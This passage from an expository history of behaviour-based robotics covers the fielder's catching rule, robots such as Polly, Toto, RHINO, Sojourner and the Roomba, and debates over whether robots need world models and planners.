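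Real baseballs meet a lot of air resistance, so the simple formula no longer holds, but the rule still works. If the fielder keeps the tangent growing steadily until the ball comes down to eye level, the ball's height above the eyes is then zero. Zero divided by any nonzero distance would give a tangent of zero, but the tangent has been growing all along. The distance must therefore also be zero, which means the fielder has reached the ball. This argument doesn't depend on the shape of the ball's path, but it assumes that the fielder can run fast enough and can see the ball the whole way.

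Researchers have disagreed about whether people actually use the rule. Peter McLeod and Zoltan Dienes (1996) filmed skilled fielders running forwards and backwards for balls from a machine 45 metres away. The fielders ran at speeds that kept the tangent growing at a nearly constant rate. They also ran through the landing place as the ball arrived, whereas someone who had calculated where the ball would land could have got there early and waited.

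Michael McBeath, Dennis Shaffer and Mary Kaiser (1995) had already proposed a different rule, partly because people are poor at seeing acceleration. Under their rule, a fielder runs so that the ball appears to move along a straight line in the visual field. This also requires no prediction of the landing place. For ordinary balls, the two rules lead to much the same running path, so film of successful catches is a weak test of which one fielders use.

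Philip Fink, Patrick Foo and William Warren (2009) had people catch balls in virtual reality and altered the ball's vertical motion in mid-flight, which can't be done with a real ball. The catchers' movements fitted the rule of running so that the ball appears to rise at a constant rate. They did not fit the rule of running so that the ball appears to follow a straight line, or a prediction of where the ball would land.

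The experiment is good evidence about catchers who can watch the ball throughout, but it doesn't show what fielders do when they turn away from a long hit, run, and look up again later. Boris Belousov and colleagues (2016) calculated the best strategy for a simulated catcher under various conditions. The best strategy resembled the simple rules when the catcher had enough time to watch the ball continuously, but it became predictive when reaction time was long compared with the ball's flight. So the two sides may both be right about different catches, and the rule replaces prediction only while the ball stays in view.

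### Polly's carpet

The fielder's rule works in any ballpark, but Ian Horswill, a student in Brooks's laboratory, investigated how much simpler a robot could be if its builder relied on the peculiarities of one particular place. His robot Polly patrolled a floor of the MIT laboratory in the early 1990s. It offered a tour to people it came across, who could accept by waving a foot. A text published by Ars Electronica, an Austrian art and technology festival, mentions robots from the laboratory that navigated by vision and gave visitors "crude tours".

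Polly found obstacles with a method far simpler than the Cart's. Its program processed about 15 black and white images a second, each 64 by 48 pixels. The carpet was plain, so empty floor produced no edges in the image. In each column of the image, the program started at the bottom and moved up until it met an edge, which it treated as the base of the nearest obstacle in that direction. The higher the edge was in the image, the farther away the obstacle was. The robot then steered towards the direction with the most free space.

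Estimating an obstacle's distance from its height in the camera image works only if the building's floor has no visible pattern and obstacles stand on it. If either condition fails, the resulting error is predictable. A strip of sunlight on the carpet has an edge, so the program treats it as an obstacle and the robot avoids it needlessly. An overhanging object is more dangerous. If the camera is half a metre above the floor and a shelf one metre ahead has its lower edge 25 centimetres up, with nothing beneath it, that edge appears at the same height in the image as a spot on the floor two metres away. The program would therefore estimate the shelf to be twice as far away as it is.

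Horswill did this kind of analysis systematically in *Analysis of Adaptation and Environment* (1995). He began with a general mechanism, such as one that measures the distance to everything in view, and replaced it step by step with ones that needed less computation. For each replacement, he stated a condition on the environment under which the robot would behave exactly as before. If obstacles stand on a flat floor, height in the image can replace measured distance. If the floor is plain, a search for edges can replace a program that separates objects from background. Together, the conditions describe where the simple robot will work, and an engineer can check them in a new building before switching the robot on.

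By then Polly was in daily use in the laboratory, so the evidence that it worked goes beyond a staged demonstration. But that evidence comes from the building the robot was designed around, so only the analysis gives reason to expect success elsewhere.

Shakey's builders had also depended on convenient surroundings, but they had prepared the rooms for the robot. Brooks thought researchers could easily deceive themselves this way, and his laboratory tried not to alter its surroundings for the robots. Horswill fitted his program to the building as he found it. Its obstacle avoidance could handle moved furniture, because a chair in a new position still stood on plain carpet.

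Polly did, however, use a simple map to work out where it was on the tour. The map was a set of small stored pictures of landmarks, each with a rough position, which the robot compared with the camera image. Polly could avoid chairs by relying on the carpet being plain, but it needed the map to identify the office it was passing.

### Whether the designer holds the model

Horswill had to know about the carpet, and Connell had to know how the doors in the building were arranged before he could write Herbert's rules. An obvious objection to these robots is that they still needed a model, and their builders had done the modelling in advance and given them the results.

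Brooks credited Stanley Rosenschein and Leslie Kaelbling with the idea that a designer can use a formal account of what an agent believes and wants, then have it "compiled away". The finished machine is a circuit that behaves as the account describes but stores no sentences about the world.

The usual reply is that the robot itself stores no such knowledge, whatever its designer knew. In the same way, a plumber who has measured the pipes in the old house could tell a guest to turn the shower tap a little, count to five and feel the water. The guest would have a comfortable shower without knowing anything about the pipes. If the plumber replaced them, the guest would go on counting to five, because only the plumber has a model of the pipes.

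This reply fits Polly's obstacle avoidance well. The program contains no description of the carpet, and on a patterned carpet the robot would stop for the pattern indefinitely because it has no belief about carpets to revise. The reply fits Herbert less well. A rule that links a southbound door to a left turn is a stored fact about one building, even though the robot can use it only for turning. Part of the floor plan could be reconstructed from the full set of rules, so they may count as an implicit model. The distinction matters for the 1970 theorem about regulators, which concerns what the regulator contains, regardless of who put it there.

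The fielder's rule is a stronger case for Brooks because it eliminates much of the knowledge. Gravity on the Moon is about a sixth as strong as on Earth, so a ball hit in the same way would travel about six times as far, and someone who had memorised where balls land on Earth would wait in the wrong place. The rule would need no change, since it contains no value for gravity and Seville Chapman did not need one to justify it. The rule still relies on the fact that running backward slows the growth of the tangent of the ball's elevation angle and running forward speeds it up. That is information about the results of actions, so it counts as a partial world model on a strict reading, but it is far less than anyone would need to calculate where a ball will land.

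## What a robot without memory cannot do, and how maps returned

The fielder's rule works with almost no memory because the ball stays in view and its apparent motion is enough to determine which way to run. Robots often have to act on less information. In perceptual aliasing, two situations produce the same sensor readings but need different actions, as with the two southbound doors that would have made Herbert's rules fail. A fixed rule that uses only current readings must treat both situations alike, so it will be wrong in at least one of them.

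### Two cells that look alike

Suppose a robot's charger stands in the middle of a corridor three cells long. The robot starts in the left or the right cell with equal probability, and its sensors detect the same bare floor in both. It should move right from the left cell and left from the right cell.

A fixed rule without memory gives the same command in both cells. "Move right" takes the robot from the left cell to the charger in one step, but from the right cell it drives the robot into the end wall forever. "Move left" fails in the same way from the left cell. A robot that tosses a coin before each step has an even chance of choosing correctly each time, so it needs two steps on average.

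One bit of memory improves on this. The robot can store its current direction and reverse it after a bump. If it sets off to the right, it needs one step from the left cell and two from the right cell, because the first step hits the wall. The average is 1.5 steps. The controller still stores nothing about the length of the corridor or the position of the charger.

The stored bit matters more in a longer corridor. With ten look-alike cells on each side of the charger, a coin-tossing robot that starts at the far end needs 110 steps on average, because it often moves back the way it came. The robot that reverses after a bump needs 10 or 11.

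Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes* that there is no limit to how much an agent can lose through aliasing. Their example has two states, which look the same to the agent, and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A earns a payoff and moves the world to the second, where B earns the same payoff and moves the world back. The wrong action in either state brings an equal penalty and leaves the state unchanged. In the table, the payoff is 1 and is discounted by a tenth for every step of delay.

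| How the agent chooses | What it receives | Discounted total |
|---|---|---:|
| It can see which state it is in | +1 every time | 10 |
| It alternates between A and B | At worst −1 once, then +1 every time | 8 at worst |
| It tosses a coin | +1 or −1 with equal probability | 0 on average |
| It always takes the same action | At best +1 once, then −1 every time | −8 at best |

If the payoff were a million, every gap in the table would be a million times as large. The alternating agent needs to remember only its last action, and it does nearly as well as an agent that can see the state.

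Aliasing also causes errors in some learning methods. Singh and colleagues analysed one called TD(0), which estimates the value of a reading from the immediate payoff and the estimated value of the next reading. If two readings both lead to the same third reading without a payoff, TD(0) assigns them the same value, even if only one of them reliably leads to a payoff a step later.

Singh and colleagues proposed searching for good memoryless policies that choose actions partly at random, rather than having agents work out the hidden state, because methods for doing that take a lot of computation and usually assume that the number of states is known in advance. But Michael Littman proved that finding the best memoryless policy is NP-hard, so no known method always stays fast as the problems grow. *Learning Policies with External Memory*, which reports Littman's result, adds that memoryless policies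 still perform fairly well in many tasks with hidden states. The proofs are about worst cases, which a given robot in a given building may never encounter.

### A cue at the start of a corridor

The robot looking for its charger could recover from a wrong guess. In a harder task, a robot enters a corridor with a lamp on each side of the entrance and a junction at the far end. One lamp lights up, and the robot has one chance to turn towards that side at the junction. By then the lamps are out of sight, and the robot's sensor readings are the same whichever lamp lit up. If each lamp is equally likely to light up, a rule without memory succeeds 50 per cent of the time, whether it always turns the same way or chooses at random. Storing one bit to record which lamp lit up raises this to 100 per cent.

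The robot could store the bit outside its controller. It could pick up a block if the left lamp lights up, then turn left at the junction if its hand is full, much as Herbert used the gap between its fingers to choose its way home. It could also respond to the left lamp by keeping close to the left wall all the way down the corridor. The 50 per cent figure therefore holds only if neither the robot's body nor its position can carry the information to the junction.

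The stored bit is still far from a world model. It records which lamp lit up, but nobody could infer from it that the corridor ends in a junction, or what the robot would find after a wrong turn. Proving that a task requires memory therefore does not prove that it requires a model, and it is easy to confuse the two when arguing against Brooks.

### How little memory is enough

A robot needs only one bit of memory for these corridors, but no fixed amount is enough for every maze. Lothar Budach proved in 1978 that for any finite state machine, however many states it has, there is a maze it cannot fully explore. That year, Manuel Blum and Dexter Kozen showed that such a machine with a compass can search any finite flat maze if it also has two pebbles it can put down, recognise and pick up.

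A pebble helps because it marks a place without using internal memory. A robot that counts its steps as it walks around a block of walls will run out of numbers if the block is big enough, since a ten-bit counter can only go up to 1,023. If it drops a pebble first, it can walk around a block of any size and stop when it reaches the pebble again.

*Mobile Robot Navigation in Enclosed Large-Scale Space* (Caselli, Doty and colleagues, 1994) describes Gator, a small tracked Lego robot that used a marker to tell when it had gone all the way around an obstacle. Gator had an arm to carry the marker, infrared sensors with a range of about 20 centimetres, and a program of less than 2 kilobytes. When it met an obstacle, it put the marker down and followed the obstacle's sides until it found the marker again. On the way, it measured the sides by counting wheel turns and detected corners from its own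 steering corrections. Repeated measurements of an obstacle's perimeter agreed to within 15 per cent.

Gator's builders also wanted it to record which obstacle lay beyond which. This took more memory than the robot had, so they could test the full mapping program only in simulation. The marker saved Gator some counting at each obstacle, but it could not replace a record of how the obstacles were arranged.

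Steven LaValle and his colleagues have studied the least that a robot's "brain" can contain and still do a given task. *The Limits of Learning and Planning* (2022) treats the brain as a system that moves from one information state to another as the robot acts and senses. An information state is what the brain retains of everything that has happened so far. A brain is minimal sufficient if it can do the task but could not do it with anything removed. The theory also includes a mathematical description of the physical world, but the robot does not automatically receive that description.

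In the corridor with the lamps, a complete history would include every reading on the way to the junction. The smallest sufficient brain only has to remember whether the left or the right lamp lit up. A robot that had to predict its readings for any sequence of actions would need to distinguish between all histories that could lead to different predictions, so even its smallest sufficient brain would be a world model.

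Sakcak, Timperi and colleagues (2023), in *A Mathematical Characterization of Minimally Sufficient Robot Brains*, proved that such minimal systems exist under reasonable assumptions about which systems count as equivalent. Under some general conditions, there is only one. These limits apply whether a learning algorithm, a planning algorithm or a human designer produces the brain. How much a robot must retain therefore depends on its task and hardware, and can range from nothing to a detailed model. If one robot manages without a model, that is evidence only about similar tasks.

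### How Toto built and used its map

A robot needs much more than one bit of memory to find its way between any two places in a building. Toto, Maja Matarić's map-building robot from Brooks's laboratory, could do this with a sonar and a compass. *A Distributed Model for Mobile Robot Environment-Learning and Navigation* (Matarić, 1990) describes Toto's three layers.

The bottom layer was a set of simple reflexes that together made Toto follow walls and the edges of furniture. The second layer detected landmarks, such as walls and corridors, from the robot's own motion. For instance, if Toto had kept roughly the same heading for a while with something close on one side, it was probably following a wall. Confidence in a landmark rose as consistent readings accumulated, and the layer reported the landmark when confidence passed a fixed threshold. Because this method did not need precise distances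 or positions, inaccurate sensors did relatively little harm.

The third layer was the map. Because the wiring of a subsumption network is fixed, Matarić supplied a set of identical blank nodes in advance, each a small group of finite state machines. When Toto found a new landmark, a free node came to represent it and set up links to the nodes of neighbouring landmarks. The number of nodes limited how many landmarks the map could hold.

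Offices contain many similar walls, so the map layer had to deal with perceptual aliasing, where different places produce the same sensor readings. Neighbouring nodes exchanged predictions of which landmark should come next. Each node compared these predictions with the detector's output and also used a rough estimate of the robot's position based on the compass. Two walls that matched on the detector could then have separate nodes, because Toto had reached them from different places. All the nodes made their comparisons at once, so Toto took no longer to find its place on a large map than on a small one.

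To send Toto somewhere, a higher layer activated the node for the goal. The activation spread from node to node, adding up the lengths of the links along the way. When it reached the node for the robot's current landmark, the robot set off in the direction with the smallest total. It chose again at each landmark, so it never had to store a complete route. If several goals were active, it headed for the nearest.

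Suppose four landmarks, A, B, C and D, form a loop. The distance from A to B is 4 metres, from B to C 3 metres, from C to D 2 metres, and from D back to A 6 metres. Toto is at A and has to go to C. The activation starts at C and reaches B with a total of 3 and D with a total of 2. It then reaches A through B with 3 + 4 = 7, and through D with 2 + 6 = 8. Toto therefore sets off towards B. Counting links would not have settled the choice, since both routes have two.

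Suppose someone blocks the passage between B and C. According to Matarić, when Toto cannot reach its goal, it detects the failure, updates the map and finds another route. Here it would remove the link between B and C. Activation from C could then reach B only through D and A, with a total of 2 + 6 + 4 = 12, so Toto would turn back.

A builder could try replacing the map with a stored signpost at each landmark for every possible goal, much as Connell wrote door rules that took Herbert home. The loop would need 12 signposts, because each of the four landmarks has three possible goals. When the passage between B and C closes, 6 of the 12 become wrong, whereas only one link in the map changes. With 50 landmarks, a robot would need 2,450 signposts. Signposts may well be enough for a robot that always goes to the same place, but a map becomes worthwhile when the robot has to accept many goals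 in a building that changes.

Matarić tested Toto in a cluttered office in more than 40 trials over two months. She attached a marker to its base and recorded its path on a floor of one-foot tiles. *Integration of Representation Into Goal-Driven Behavior-Based Robots* reports that in about a third of the trials, sensor noise caused the robot to follow a boundary without recognising it as a landmark. That is a high miss rate for a map made of landmarks, although a robot that keeps exploring may detect landmarks it missed earlier.

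Caselli and colleagues pointed out that Toto also depended on always having a compass heading, if only to the nearest of 16 directions, and on what seemed to be a constant supply of landmarks. They could not tell how it would behave in a large open space where landmarks were farther apart than its sensors could reach.

### Whether Toto supports Brooks

Brooks presented Toto as support for his approach, because it planned routes with a map that was not central, symbolic or open to manipulation. The machines that stored the landmarks also computed the route, and no separate program built or searched the map. Brooks added that a robot only sometimes needs a map, because it can do many seemingly intelligent navigation tasks without one.

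But Toto's map is a world model in the sense defined earlier, and his slogan appears to rule out such models. The link between A and B records that following a certain boundary from A leads to B after 4 metres, which predicts the result of an action. The map is also fairly explicit, since it forms a separate layer that takes a goal from another part of the program and returns a direction.

An ordinary computer could store the same landmarks and links in a table and find the same route, for example with the standard shortest-route method that Edsger Dijkstra published in 1959. Spreading the map over many small machines changes how the robot computes the route, but not what information it has about the building.

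Toto's decentralised design let all the nodes work in parallel, which was useful on the small processors of 1990, but the nodes could compute only what their wiring provided for. A table of the same information is more flexible, because another program can copy it to a second robot or search it for a doorway whose closure would cut the building in two.

Toto is therefore good evidence that a robot can use a map without a central symbolic model, as Brooks claimed without reservation. It counts against the stronger claim that a robot needs no model of any kind, at least for travel between arbitrary places, but Brooks had rejected that reading of his work. Toto is harder to reconcile with his slogan that the world is its own best model. When Toto is at A and has to reach C, its sensors register nothing that favours going through B rather than D. It has to choose using stored links, and can rely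 on the world itself only for details such as a chair in the way.

Researchers outside Brooks's laboratory also built maps from a robot's own behaviour. Kuipers and Byun (1991), in *A Robot Exploration and Mapping Strategy Based on a Semantic Hierarchy of Spatial Representations*, had a robot travel between distinctive places. It followed a path until it was near such a place, then adjusted its position step by step until its sensor readings fitted the place best. For example, it might look for the point equally far from three walls. This removed the small errors made on the way, so they could not build up over a long journey. The robot could then store the building as a network of places and paths, and add geometric details such as path lengths.

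### Maps that allow for error

Both designs relied little on accurate measurement, because measurement errors soon ruin a detailed floor plan. A robot whose heading is wrong by one degree will be about half a metre off to the side after 30 metres. During the 1990s, several research groups got detailed floor plans to work by having the robot keep track of its uncertainty. The robot stores a probability for every position it might be in, and revises these probabilities whenever it moves or takes a reading.

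A robot might have a map of a ring-shaped corridor with ten positions and identical doors at positions 2, 3 and 7, but not know where in the corridor it is. Each position then starts with a probability of 10 per cent. The robot's door detector is right 80 per cent of the time. When it registers a door, the probability of each of the three door positions rises to about 21 per cent. The robot then moves to the next higher position and registers another door. Only a robot that started at position 2 would really have met two doors in a row. Position 3 now has a probability of about 43 per cent, and no other position has more than 11 per cent.

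A robot can also deal with perceptual aliasing by combining its sensor readings and movements with a map. When all the doors look the same, a single reading cannot identify the place, but two readings and the movement between them favour one part of the map. For every position the robot might be in, the program has to work out where a movement would take it and what the sensors would then register. The map is a world model that the program uses continually, and it was central to the museum robots of the late 1990s.

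RHINO, one of these robots, guided visitors around the Deutsches Museum in Bonn in 1997. *Experiences with an Interactive Museum Tour-Guide Robot* (1999), by Wolfram Burgard and colleagues, reports that in six days RHINO operated for 47 hours, travelled 18.6 kilometres and guided more than 2,000 visitors. While moving, it averaged about 1.3 kilometres an hour, hundreds of times as fast as the Stanford Cart. It had six collisions, all at low speed. The researchers attributed only one to the software, which had not located the robot accurately enough.

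RHINO used its map to avoid collisions and work out its position, as well as to plan its route. Some exhibits had glass cases that the robot's sensors could not detect. The researchers had entered these on the map, and the program that avoided collisions treated them as if the sensors had registered them. A robot with the same sensors but no stored information could have discovered the glass only by touching it. In a crowd, if a sensor measured a much shorter distance than the map indicated, the reading probably came from a person, and RHINO could ignore it when working out its position.

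A second robot, Minerva, worked for two weeks in 1998 at the National Museum of American History in Washington. Sebastian Thrun and colleagues reported that it travelled more than 44 kilometres, at speeds of up to 163 centimetres a second. RHINO's builders had made its map by hand, whereas Minerva's program computed a map from sensor data collected while a person steered the robot around the museum. Computing a map this way is harder than finding a position on a finished one, because the program has to estimate the map and the robot's path together.

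Minerva also had a map of the ceiling, which it could compare with images from an upward-pointing camera when visitors blocked its view of the walls. The route planner used the maps to predict where the robot was likely to lose track of its position, such as the middle of a large open hall, and favoured somewhat longer routes past features the robot could recognise. A controller without a model would have trouble doing this, because the robot has to change course before its sensor readings become unhelpful.

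Neither trial compared a robot with a map to the same robot without one. RHINO and Minerva also had laser sensors and much faster computers than the Cart, so their maps do not fully explain their speed. Both also had a fast program for avoiding collisions, so their designers shared Brooks's concern with responding quickly. But Brooks had forecast that better hardware would not make detailed central models workable, and within twenty years of the Cart, robots with such models were moving through crowds at up to walking speed.

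## What the approach delivered and where it stopped

A six-wheeled rover called Sojourner began driving on Mars in July 1997. It carried no detailed map, unlike RHINO, which relied on one to guide visitors around a museum in Bonn that year. Sojourner came out of several years of work at NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory (JPL) on behaviour control, the family of methods that includes the subsumption architecture. A behaviour-controlled robot has a set of simple activities, each linking sensors to motors, and a rule that determines which of them run at any moment.

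### Rovers with small computers

A radio signal takes about 6 to 45 minutes to travel to Mars and back, so nobody on Earth can steer a rover around a rock as the rover approaches it. Ivlev, Gat and colleagues (1994) explained that a planetary rover therefore needs some autonomy, but that a small rover can support only a small computer, mostly because of the computer's power use. Behaviour control suited such a computer. David Miller, also at JPL, argued that a rover could do many complex tasks by switching behaviours on and off to fit the situation. Engineers could then shrink everything except the scientific payload and the radio link to Earth.

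Some early robots of this kind worked well. *On Three-Layer Architectures* (Gat, 1998) describes Tooth, a robot 30 centimetres long with two microcontrollers, each with about 2,000 bytes of memory. It searched for styrofoam cups, picked them up and took them to a light bulb that served as a beacon. A year later, Rocky III did a similar job outdoors. By Gat's account, both robots ran many dozens of trials without failing. He added that Herbert, which completed its whole job at most once, had attempted something much harder because it found its cans by vision.

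The next prototype, Rocky IV, became the baseline design for a Mars mission then due to launch in 1996, as Gat, Behar and colleagues (1993) reported in *Behavior control for planetary exploration*. According to a caption in JPL Robotics' *Rocky 4 (circa 1992)* (2006), a field demonstration of this rover led to the decision to build Sojourner.

Sojourner used only part of the approach on Mars. It avoided obstacles by itself: it rolled forward about 6.5 centimetres, stopped, checked the ground ahead with lasers and cameras, and turned away from anything too high or too steep. Operators on Earth chose its route, using three-dimensional images from the lander to pick a series of points for it to drive through. They also corrected its estimate of its position about once a day. The rover travelled about 100 metres in roughly 12 weeks.

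Sojourner is good evidence that a robot with a very small computer can avoid rocks without a stored map. But its operators planned every route using a model of the terrain, so it doesn't show that the mission could have done without one. Spirit and Opportunity, which landed in 2004, used their much faster onboard computers to map the nearby ground.

### Cleaning a floor without a map

In 1990 Brooks founded iRobot with Helen Greiner and Colin Angle, who had built Genghis as a student. Its Roomba vacuum cleaner went on sale in 2002 and became by far the most widely used robot of this type. The first model drove in a growing spiral until it bumped into something. It then either followed the edge of the obstacle for a while or turned through a partly random angle and drove straight until the next bump. Sensors underneath detected stairs. The robot stored timers and a few other values, but no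 record of where it had been.

A rough calculation shows why this was good enough. Suppose a robot cleans a strip 20 centimetres wide and moves at 25 centimetres a second. It sweeps 3 square metres a minute, so it would finish an empty room of 20 square metres in just under 7 minutes if it never crossed its own path. If its strips fall at random instead, then after sweeping k times the area of the room it has missed about e^(−k) of the floor. That is 37 per cent after 7 minutes, 5 per cent after 20 and less than 2 per cent after 27. A map would make cleaning about four times as fast, but few owners mind the extra time if the robot cleans while they are at work.

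The calculation fails for a whole flat because the strips are no longer spread evenly. A robot that bounces at random leaves a room only when it happens to reach the doorway, and it cannot detect whether it has just cleaned the next room. Users also cannot send it to a specific room, such as the kitchen.

iRobot added a map in 2015 with the Roomba 980, which used a camera to locate itself, cleaned in straight rows, and could recharge and then resume where it had stopped. A model from 2018 stored the floor plan between runs, so that owners could name a room for it to clean. As with Toto, the map was worth having once the robot had to accept many different goals.

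iRobot's rivals had adopted mapping earlier. Neato Robotics put a rotating laser on its first vacuum cleaner in 2010, and from 2016 Chinese companies, including Roborock, sold laser-mapping robots at lower prices and took much of the market. Amazon agreed to buy iRobot in 2022, but the two companies abandoned the deal in January 2024 after European regulators objected. In March 2025 iRobot launched a new range that mapped by laser, and in the same month warned investors that it might not survive another year. It filed for bankruptcy in December 2025, under a plan to hand the company to Picea, the Chinese manufacturer that made its robots and had recently bought iRobot's main loan. iRobot expected to complete the plan by February 2026.

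iRobot's bankruptcy is weak evidence that robots need maps. The company had been selling robots with maps for ten years by then, and Neato, whose robots had maps from the start, closed in 2023. Price, debt and a blocked merger affect a company's survival at least as much as its navigation software does. The Roomba's early success is also weak evidence about the value of maps, because buyers in 2002 were comparing it with pushing a vacuum cleaner themselves. The sales figures do show that a robot can clean floors slowly without a map.

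### Layers that get in each other's way

In the laboratory, progress depended on adding layers. In *Intelligence without Representation*, completed in 1987, Brooks reported running three layers on a physical robot and six in simulation. He planned about fourteen for the robot Herbert and aimed to reach the intelligence of an insect within two years. He also asked how many layers a builder could add before their interactions became too complex, and whether such fixed networks could learn.

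Two years later Genghis walked rather like an insect but did little else that an insect does. In 1990 Brooks admitted in *Challenges for Complete Creature Architectures* that he did not know how well these methods would scale. He also had no way to predict what conflicts would arise when he combined behaviours. The number of pairs that could conflict grows quickly, from 3 with three layers to 91 with fourteen and 780 with 40 separate behaviours, about as many as Herbert had. Most pairs never interact, but a builder without analytical tools has to find out by trial which ones do.

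Allen's design shows how a conflict arises. Suppose a builder fits Allen with a bigger bumper and doubles the push from every obstacle to keep the robot farther away. In the units used earlier, a wall d metres away now pushes with 2/d² instead of 1/d², while the explore layer still pulls towards its goal with 1.5. Push and pull now balance 1.15 metres from the wall instead of 0.82, so the robot can no longer reach a goal 1 metre from the wall, even though the explore layer is unchanged. If the builder strengthens the pull to compensate, the robot will pass closer to every obstacle on the way, which defeats the purpose of the first change.

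Ralph Hartley and Frank Pipitone ran into this problem when they used a slightly modified subsumption architecture to fly a simulated aircraft. In *Experiments with the Subsumption Architecture* (1991), they named insufficient modularity as the architecture's most important fault. In a passage Gat reproduces, they explained that upper layers interfere with the internal workings of lower ones, so nobody can design the layers independently. Even a small change to a low-level behaviour, or to the vehicle, meant redesigning the whole controller.

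Brooks had suggested that behaviours should communicate through the world, as Herbert's arm did when it responded to the wheels stopping. Hartley and Pipitone mostly found this unhelpful, because very similar states of the world could mean different things in different contexts. An aircraft 30 metres up and sinking, for instance, may be landing normally or about to crash. They also found that a low layer should sometimes override a higher one. During a landing, the higher layer that brings the aircraft down has to override the low layer that keeps it away from the ground, but if a truck drives onto the runway, the low layer should take priority. Suppression gives the newer layer priority whenever it sends a message, so the builder has to foresee the truck and program the landing layer to allow for it.

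Brooks's group worked on managing the interactions between layers. Pattie Maes devised a scheme that switched whole sections of the network on and off. Brooks and Paul Viola added a system modelled on lobster hormones, in which a sensor reading could temporarily make some behaviours more likely and others less likely. Brooks conceded in 1991 that interactions could become more complex as layers were added, and claimed only that these mechanisms had provided "breathing room".

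Gat called the result an apparent "capability ceiling". He wrote that Herbert was the high point of subsumption and that no later robot built that way had matched it. This slightly understates Toto's achievement, since Toto did something Herbert could not, although it used a map to do it.

### Cog

Brooks next went from robots modelled on simple animals straight to a humanoid. In *Building Brains for Bodies* (1993), he and Lynn Andrea Stein proposed a robot, later named Cog, that would see, hear, speak and handle objects. They expected it to learn to "think" by using its bodily experience to master more and more abstract tasks. This followed from Brooks's boldest claim, that reasoning should come fairly easily once perception and movement are in place, and Cog was the closest thing to a test of it.

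Cog had a head, a torso and two arms, but no legs. Over about ten years it acquired many separate skills. To learn to point at things it saw, it tried, observed where its hand ended up, and corrected the command. Matthew Williamson gave its arm joints simple oscillators that responded to the forces on the joints. When Cog held a crank or a saw, the oscillators synchronised with the movement, so the arm could turn the crank or saw wood without equations describing the arm or the tool. Paul Fitzpatrick and Giorgio Metta had Cog swipe at objects on a table. Whatever began to move at the moment of contact was probably a single object, which helped the program separate it from the background.

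These results fit Brooks's approach well, since the robot gets information by acting instead of working it out from a stored description. But the skills remained separate, and nothing like abstract thought emerged from them. Work on Cog had ended by 2003, and the robot went to the MIT Museum. The project's failure to reach its main goal is weak evidence against Brooks's forecast about reasoning, because no other method of the time produced a robot with a small child's abilities either.

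### Too many plans

If hand-built layers stop working at some point, the cause could be the builders' limited skill or a limit on all reactive controllers. Matthew Ginsberg, whose objection to Pengi came up earlier, claimed to have found such a limit. In *Universal Planning* (1989), he considered an agent that never plans and has a stored response for every situation. Marcel Schoppers had called such a set of responses a universal plan. With n independent yes-or-no sensor readings, a table of responses needs 2^n rows.

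Ginsberg knew that a circuit can be much smaller than a table, so he counted circuits as well. Take the simplest case, in which the agent only decides whether to act or not. Each of the 2^n situations can receive either answer, so there are 2^(2^n) different plans. A logic gate with two inputs can be of 16 types, and each input can come from any sensor or any other gate. With g gates, there are therefore at most

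16^g × (g + n)^(2g+1)

different circuits. There are far more plans than small circuits, so most plans need a large one. The table gives the approximate number of gates at which this formula catches up with the number of plans.

| Sensors | Situations | Gates needed for a typical plan |
|---:|---:|---:|
| 10 | 1,024 | 63 |
| 20 | 1 million | 31,000 |
| 30 | 1 billion | 20 million |
| 40 | 1 trillion | 15 billion |

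The numbers are somewhat smaller than Ginsberg's own estimate, which was on the order of 2^n, but they still grow exponentially. The mathematics is sound, but a typical plan in this sense is one that someone could make by tossing a coin for every situation, and no robot needs a plan like that. Ginsberg accepted that useful plans might be exceptions, but demanded an argument that they were.

He thought they mostly were not, and gave the example of someone stacking two blocks while a baby keeps moving the first one. After a while, the person might carry both blocks together or lock the baby in the bathroom. The choice depends on many details, including whose baby it is. As a test case, he proposed stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks can stand in more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements, and a universal plan needs a response to each.

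Chapman solved this puzzle with his second program, Blockhead. In his demonstration, it handled 45 blocks, which have about 10^56 arrangements, with a central circuit of 152 gates. The circuit can be that small because hardly anything about an arrangement matters at a given moment. A program can handle any number of blocks by repeating the same few steps. It finds the next letter and checks whether another block is on top of it. If so, it moves the top block aside, and if not, it adds the letter to the stack.

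Ginsberg had already objected to an earlier solution by Nils Nilsson, which used special sensors that reported how much of "fruitcake" was finished. Blockhead is less open to this objection, because its visual system was a small part of Pengi's, which Chapman and Agre had built for a video game. But the program depended heavily on that visual system, which could examine one block after another before the program acted. Blockhead therefore shows that a small circuit can handle a vast number of situations if it can direct its own sensing, but not that such a circuit could have produced the idea of the bathroom.

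Ginsberg's argument also had a problem, which he recognised. A computer that runs a planner is itself a collection of gates, so an argument against all small circuits would rule out planners too. He replied that people can evidently work out what to do, which depends on the world being fairly predictable. But the regularities that make planning possible might also make a compact set of reactions possible, and his counting argument cannot rule that out.

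*AI Magazine* Vol. 10 No. 4 (1989) printed the whole exchange, including a defence by Schoppers and Ginsberg's response. *On the Size of Reactive Plans* (Jonsson and Bäckström, 1996) gave a more precise answer. It proved that, for planning problems in general, a universal plan cannot be small, quick to use and reliably successful all at once, unless a widely believed conjecture in complexity theory is false. The difficulty disappears if either the size or the time may grow without limit. A small plan with unlimited time can search for a solution at every step, which makes it a planner.

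The two sides were closer than the titles of their papers suggest. Ginsberg accepted stored reactions for playing a video game, for walking, and even for every reasonably likely contingency, but he objected to an agent that had only those reactions to rely on when something unlikely happened.

### A planner on top

The obvious compromise is to let reactions handle most moments and call a planner for the rest. Several groups of roboticists were already building robots this way for practical reasons. Tooth and Rocky III were reliable partly because their higher layers gave the lower ones advice or input instead of overriding them, as higher layers do in subsumption. But someone had to rewrite either robot's program to give it a new task.

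Gat recounts that at least three groups arrived at nearly the same solution at about the same time. One group was led by Connell, who had programmed Herbert. James Firby had given the earliest description of the design in his 1989 thesis. It has three parts, which Gat distinguishes by the information they store:

- The **controller** runs fast loops such as following a wall. It stores nothing, or only values that expire after a short time.
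- The **sequencer** chooses which loop should run next. It remembers what has happened so far, but does not search for plans.
- The **deliberator** does slow work such as planning a route, which requires predictions about the future. The robot may change from one behaviour to another several times before the deliberator finishes.

This division addresses weaknesses in both approaches. A stored model can stop matching the world, which was Shakey's problem. A robot without stored information avoids that problem but depends on its current sensor readings, which can be wrong. When sonar hits a smooth wall at a shallow angle, the sound bounces away from the sensor and the wall seems to vanish. Gat thought a robot should sometimes remember that a wall was there a moment ago and conclude that it probably still is.

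His robot Alfred did this. When a sonar reading suddenly became much longer than the last known distance to the wall, the controller rejected it and turned the robot back to the heading it had at the last good reading. If Alfred travelled two metres without a good reading, it stopped.

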